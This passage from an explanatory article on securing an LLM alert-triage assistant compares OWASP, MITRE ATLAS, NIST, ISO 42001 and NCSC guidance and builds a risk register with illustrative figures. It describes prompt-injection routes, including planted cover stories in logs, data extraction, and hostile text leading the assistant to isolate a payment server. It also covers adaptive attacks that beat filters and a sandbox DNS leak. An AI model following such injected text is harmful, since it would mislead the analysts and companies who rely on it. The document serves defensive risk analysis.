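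The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit best known for its list of common weaknesses in websites. Its 2025 list for LLM applications puts prompt injection first and includes *excessive agency*, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. Its December 2025 list for agentic applications begins with the hijacking of an agent's goals, followed by risks that include tool misuse, unexpected code execution and memory poisoning. It also covers the exploitation of people's trust in agents, such as when an analyst approves a request because the model's summary sounded convincing.

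OWASP's lists are short enough for a team to go through in an afternoon, and they include countermeasures such as separating untrusted content, running tools in sandboxes and asking a person to approve high-risk actions. Each top ten covers only a selection of risks, in an order that reflects its contributors' judgement about applications in general. A security team would probably rank a false benign verdict higher than most developers would.

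MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public collection of methods that attackers have used or could use against AI systems. ATLAS groups these methods by the attacker's aim at each stage and links them to case studies and mitigations. A tester can use it to write a realistic attack on the triage assistant, from first contact to stolen data, whereas a top-ten list would produce ten separate checks.

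NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge and describes matching mitigations. The new edition is a draft dated 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December, and NIST says it concentrates on attacks against agents. It supplies common terms for later standards but doesn't tell a company which control to install. Willison (2024) quoted an earlier edition's conclusion that there was "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" to adversarial prompting, which is a sensible assumption for any risk assessment.

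ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. The company has to assess its AI risks, choose controls, and explain why it adopted or left out each control in the standard's annex, which covers matters such as policies, roles, data and suppliers. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an independent reference page, calls the standard the certifiable complement to NIST's framework. A certificate shows customers that the company has a working process for decisions about AI, but it is very little evidence of whether text in the username field of a failed login can cause an LLM to close an alert.

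In an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that a team should first ask whether to use a model at all. He advises designers to rely on fixed safeguards outside the model, but says a language model may be the wrong tool for the job if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### Which documents name the controls

| Document | Position in late 2026 | Controls it names | What it leaves to the user |
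|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0 current, revision under way | Human oversight, in general terms | Every technical control, and the acceptable risk |
| Generative AI Profile | Final since July 2024 | Attack testing, human review | How to isolate the model and limit its tools |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Human oversight of AI actions, data provenance | How to achieve each result |
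| SP 800-53 | Current catalogue, no overlay for agents | Isolation, allow-lists, sandboxing and approval, for systems in general | How each applies to a model |
| NIST's agent identity tenets | Blog post, guide to follow | Least privilege, separate access rules, human involvement | The products and settings |
| OWASP lists | Published | Isolation, allow-lists, sandboxing and approval, for AI applications | How strict to make each one |
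| MITRE ATLAS | In regular revision | Separation of agent components, tool limits, approval | Which attacks matter most |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | None of the four specifically | The choice, which an auditor will ask it to justify |
| NCSC article | Published December 2025 | Fixed limits outside the model | Which limits, and whether to use a model at all |

A team needs at least two documents, because those that name controls don't rank them for a particular company, and those that describe how to rank them name few. For the triage assistant, OWASP's agentic list and NIST's framework make a reasonable pair, with SP 800-53 added for companies that already use it. NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions from its playbook and overlays as suit them.

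### A risk register for the triage assistant

A *risk register* is a table that lists each risk with its likelihood, its impact, the controls against it and the person responsible. Many registers score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. A frequent minor incident (5 × 1) then gets the same score as a rare disaster (1 × 5), so the register below gives impact in money and likelihood as a yearly frequency.

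All the numbers are invented for illustration. Likelihood is the number of successful attacks expected in a year, and impact is the average cost of each one. The arrows show the change once the controls are in place.

| Harm | Likelihood | Impact | Main controls | Test | Residual risk per year | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False benign verdict | 6 → 1 | $20,000 → $20,000 | Verified fact behind every benign verdict, a person for most closures | Plant cover stories in copies of old cases | $20,000 | Head of the operations centre |
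| Aborted analysis | 6 → 6 | $5,000 → $200 | Unfinished analyses go to an analyst | Submit oversized files and false error messages | $1,200 | Lead triage analyst |
| Data leak | 1 → 0.4 | $200,000 → $30,000 | Searches limited to the case, outbound proxy | Plant a dummy key in the logs and try to extract it | $12,000 | Head of data protection |
| Harmful action | 1 → 0.25 | $50,000 → $200 | Approval, refusal for critical machines | Describe the network gateway as a laptop in a log | $50 | Head of IT operations |

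Without the controls, data leaks are the largest risk at $200,000 a year, followed by false verdicts at $120,000. With the controls, false verdicts become the largest risk. The controls make them rarer, but when one occurs, the intruder goes unnoticed for just as long and does the same damage.

In the row for aborted analyses, by contrast, attacks succeed as often as before, but each one now takes an analyst about twenty minutes instead of leaving an intrusion unread in the queue. A register that recorded only attack success rates would not show this improvement.

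#### Lowering the chance or capping the damage

A team with money for one more control often has to choose between making an attack less likely to succeed and limiting what a success can cost. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *D* the damage if at least one does. If the attempts are independent, the expected loss from *k* attempts is

L = D × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ).

Suppose that, without controls, an attempt to extract data from the triage assistant succeeds 20 percent of the time, and each success costs $200,000. A better filter would lower the success rate to 2 percent. Restricting each search to the machines in the alert would leave the rate at 20 percent but reduce the cost of each success to $30,000.

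| Attempts | Neither control | Filter only | Restricted search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $600 |
| 10 | $178,500 | $36,600 | $26,800 | $5,500 |
| 50 | $200,000 | $127,200 | $30,000 | $19,100 |

The filter is the better choice against a single attempt. By the sixth attempt the restricted search is better, and by the fiftieth the loss with the filter is more than four times as large. With enough attempts, an attack is almost certain to succeed under either control, but restricting the search caps the loss at $30,000.

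This result assumes that the attempts are independent and that the cap applies across all of them. If a text that fails once always fails, the filter remains the better choice. The filter is also better if every new alert exposes a different $30,000 worth of records, because ten attempts would then cost $60,000 on average. To prevent this, the company would need to limit what the assistant can read per day as well as per case.

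#### From advice to automatic action

The best control also depends on whether a person reviews the model's requested action before it is carried out. Suppose hostile text leads the triage assistant to request isolation of the payment server once a year. The resulting outage costs $50,000, or $30,000 if the isolation ends automatically after a set time, which shortens the outage. The next table uses two approval rates for harmful requests from Hossain and colleagues: 55 percent with a short description and about 24 percent with the best screen.

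| Control | Expected loss if an analyst must approve | Expected loss if isolation is automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Short description, no other control | $27,500 | $50,000 |
| Better approval screen | $12,000 | $50,000 |
| Isolation that ends after a set time | $16,500 | $30,000 |

The better screen is more useful than the time limit while the assistant only advises, but it becomes useless once isolation is automatic because nobody looks at it. Never isolating critical machines would be more effective than either control in both settings, which is why the rule table includes it.

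A change of this kind should therefore reopen the register, even if the model and its prompt stay the same. The OCC (2026), the US office that supervises national banks, takes a comparable approach and has given its examiners a framework with risk tiers for AI and agents. The framework separates human-in-the-loop controls, where a person takes part in the decision, from human-on-the-loop controls, where a person supervises and can intervene.

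#### Accepting what remains

With the controls in place, the company in the example still has an expected loss of $33,250 a year and must decide whether to spend more to reduce it. Suppose it paid a second analyst $15,000 a year to re-examine the alerts closed each week, and the analyst found missed intrusions early enough to halve their damage. The residual risk of false verdicts would fall from $20,000 to $10,000 a year, so the company would on average spend $15,000 to save $10,000.

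The company might still decide to pay. An average loss of $20,000 could come from many small incidents or from a one-in-a-hundred incident that closes the business, and the register's single figure doesn't distinguish between them. The owner should record the worst plausible loss next to the average and ask whether the company could survive it. Insurance may cover part of the loss, but it doesn't help detect an intruder whose alert the assistant closed.

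If the company accepts the risk, the record should state who accepted it, why, and when the acceptance expires. It should also list the events that would end the acceptance early, which for the triage assistant would include a new tool, a new model, a failed test, or permission to do automatically what it used to recommend. The person who signs must have the authority to accept the possible losses. An engineer who runs the assistant can estimate the chance that it isolates the payment server, but the manager whose customers would be unable to pay should decide whether that chance is tolerable.

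### Likelihood scores against an adaptive attacker

Critics of such registers can argue that the likelihood column is guesswork. Unlike storms or disk failures, attackers study the company's defences, so last year's frequency may have no predictive value once someone finds a text that gets past them. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues support this argument, and Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst showed that guesses can also overestimate the risk.

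One reply is that the team seldom needs an exact figure. In the example above, the filter beats the restricted search against a single attempt only if

q × $200,000 < 20% × $30,000,

where *q* is the attack's success rate with the filter. That works out at 3 percent. The team has to judge which side of 3 percent the filter will fall on, which is a much easier question than its exact rate. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, *q* for the PIGuard filter was 0 percent with fixed attacks and 71 percent with the search attack. In the first case the filter wins. In the second it leaves an expected loss of $142,000, against at most $30,000 with the restricted search. The choice depends on whether the company expects an attacker who adapts, and the register makes that assumption visible.

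The team can also fill in the likelihood column twice, once with its best estimate and once assuming that every attack succeeds. The second version puts the NCSC's assumption into numbers. Controls that only lower the chance of success make no difference in that version, so it shows the damage that permissions, allow-lists and sandboxes would still allow. A control that looks worthwhile in both versions is a safe choice.

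These replies support the ranking of controls better than the totals. Nobody knows how many skilled attackers will try the triage assistant next year, so the $33,250 is useful for comparing options but would be misleading in a budget forecast. The company can improve the estimate by counting the injections its filters flag and the tool calls its policy engine blocks, although both counts will omit attacks that succeed without being detected.

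### Whether compliance can replace testing

A company with an ISO certificate and a completed checklist might feel entitled to skip the tests in the register, with some justification. Testers find only what they think to look for, while a catalogue helps a team remember dull but important tasks such as revoking old credentials. An outside auditor is also less likely than the company's own staff to overlook an awkward gap.

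But an audit usually establishes that a control exists and that people follow the procedure for it, not that the control works. ChatGPT's code environment would have passed a checklist item on blocked internet access despite the DNS leak that Check Point Research found there. Only an attempt to get data out reveals that kind of gap. Compliance documents also do not keep up with this field. The agent overlay is missing and the Cyber AI Profile is a draft, so a company that waited for finished guidance would have run its assistant through all of 2026 without any.

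The frameworks don't support the substitution. *Measure* in NIST's framework consists mainly of testing, and the OCC lists compliance, testing and independent challenge as separate components. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends to AI the logic behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof. The agency presents it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. The triage assistant's owner can't use a general proof to estimate how often an attack will succeed, but it is a reason not to treat any single approval as permanent.

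#### Evidence that frameworks improve outcomes

There is little direct evidence on whether organisations that use NIST's AI framework suffer fewer or smaller incidents. NIST describes in detail how it developed the framework through public comments and well-attended workshops, which is a good reason to think it reflects wide experience. But its effect on incidents would be difficult to measure, because the framework is voluntary, companies adopt different parts of it, and they rarely publish their failures.

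The nearest encouraging figure comes from ordinary computer security. The UK government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. The controls may not account for the whole difference, because careful companies are more likely to join such a scheme. Cyber Essentials also prescribes a short list of specific technical measures, such as firewalls and prompt updates, so the figure at most supports naming controls and checking them. It provides little evidence about a management process that leaves the choice of controls open.

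The company could collect its own evidence by keeping one set of attacks unchanged, letting testers revise another, and running both before and after each change the risk register recommends. If neither the success rates nor the damage the attacks cause has changed after a year, the register has produced no measurable improvement in security.
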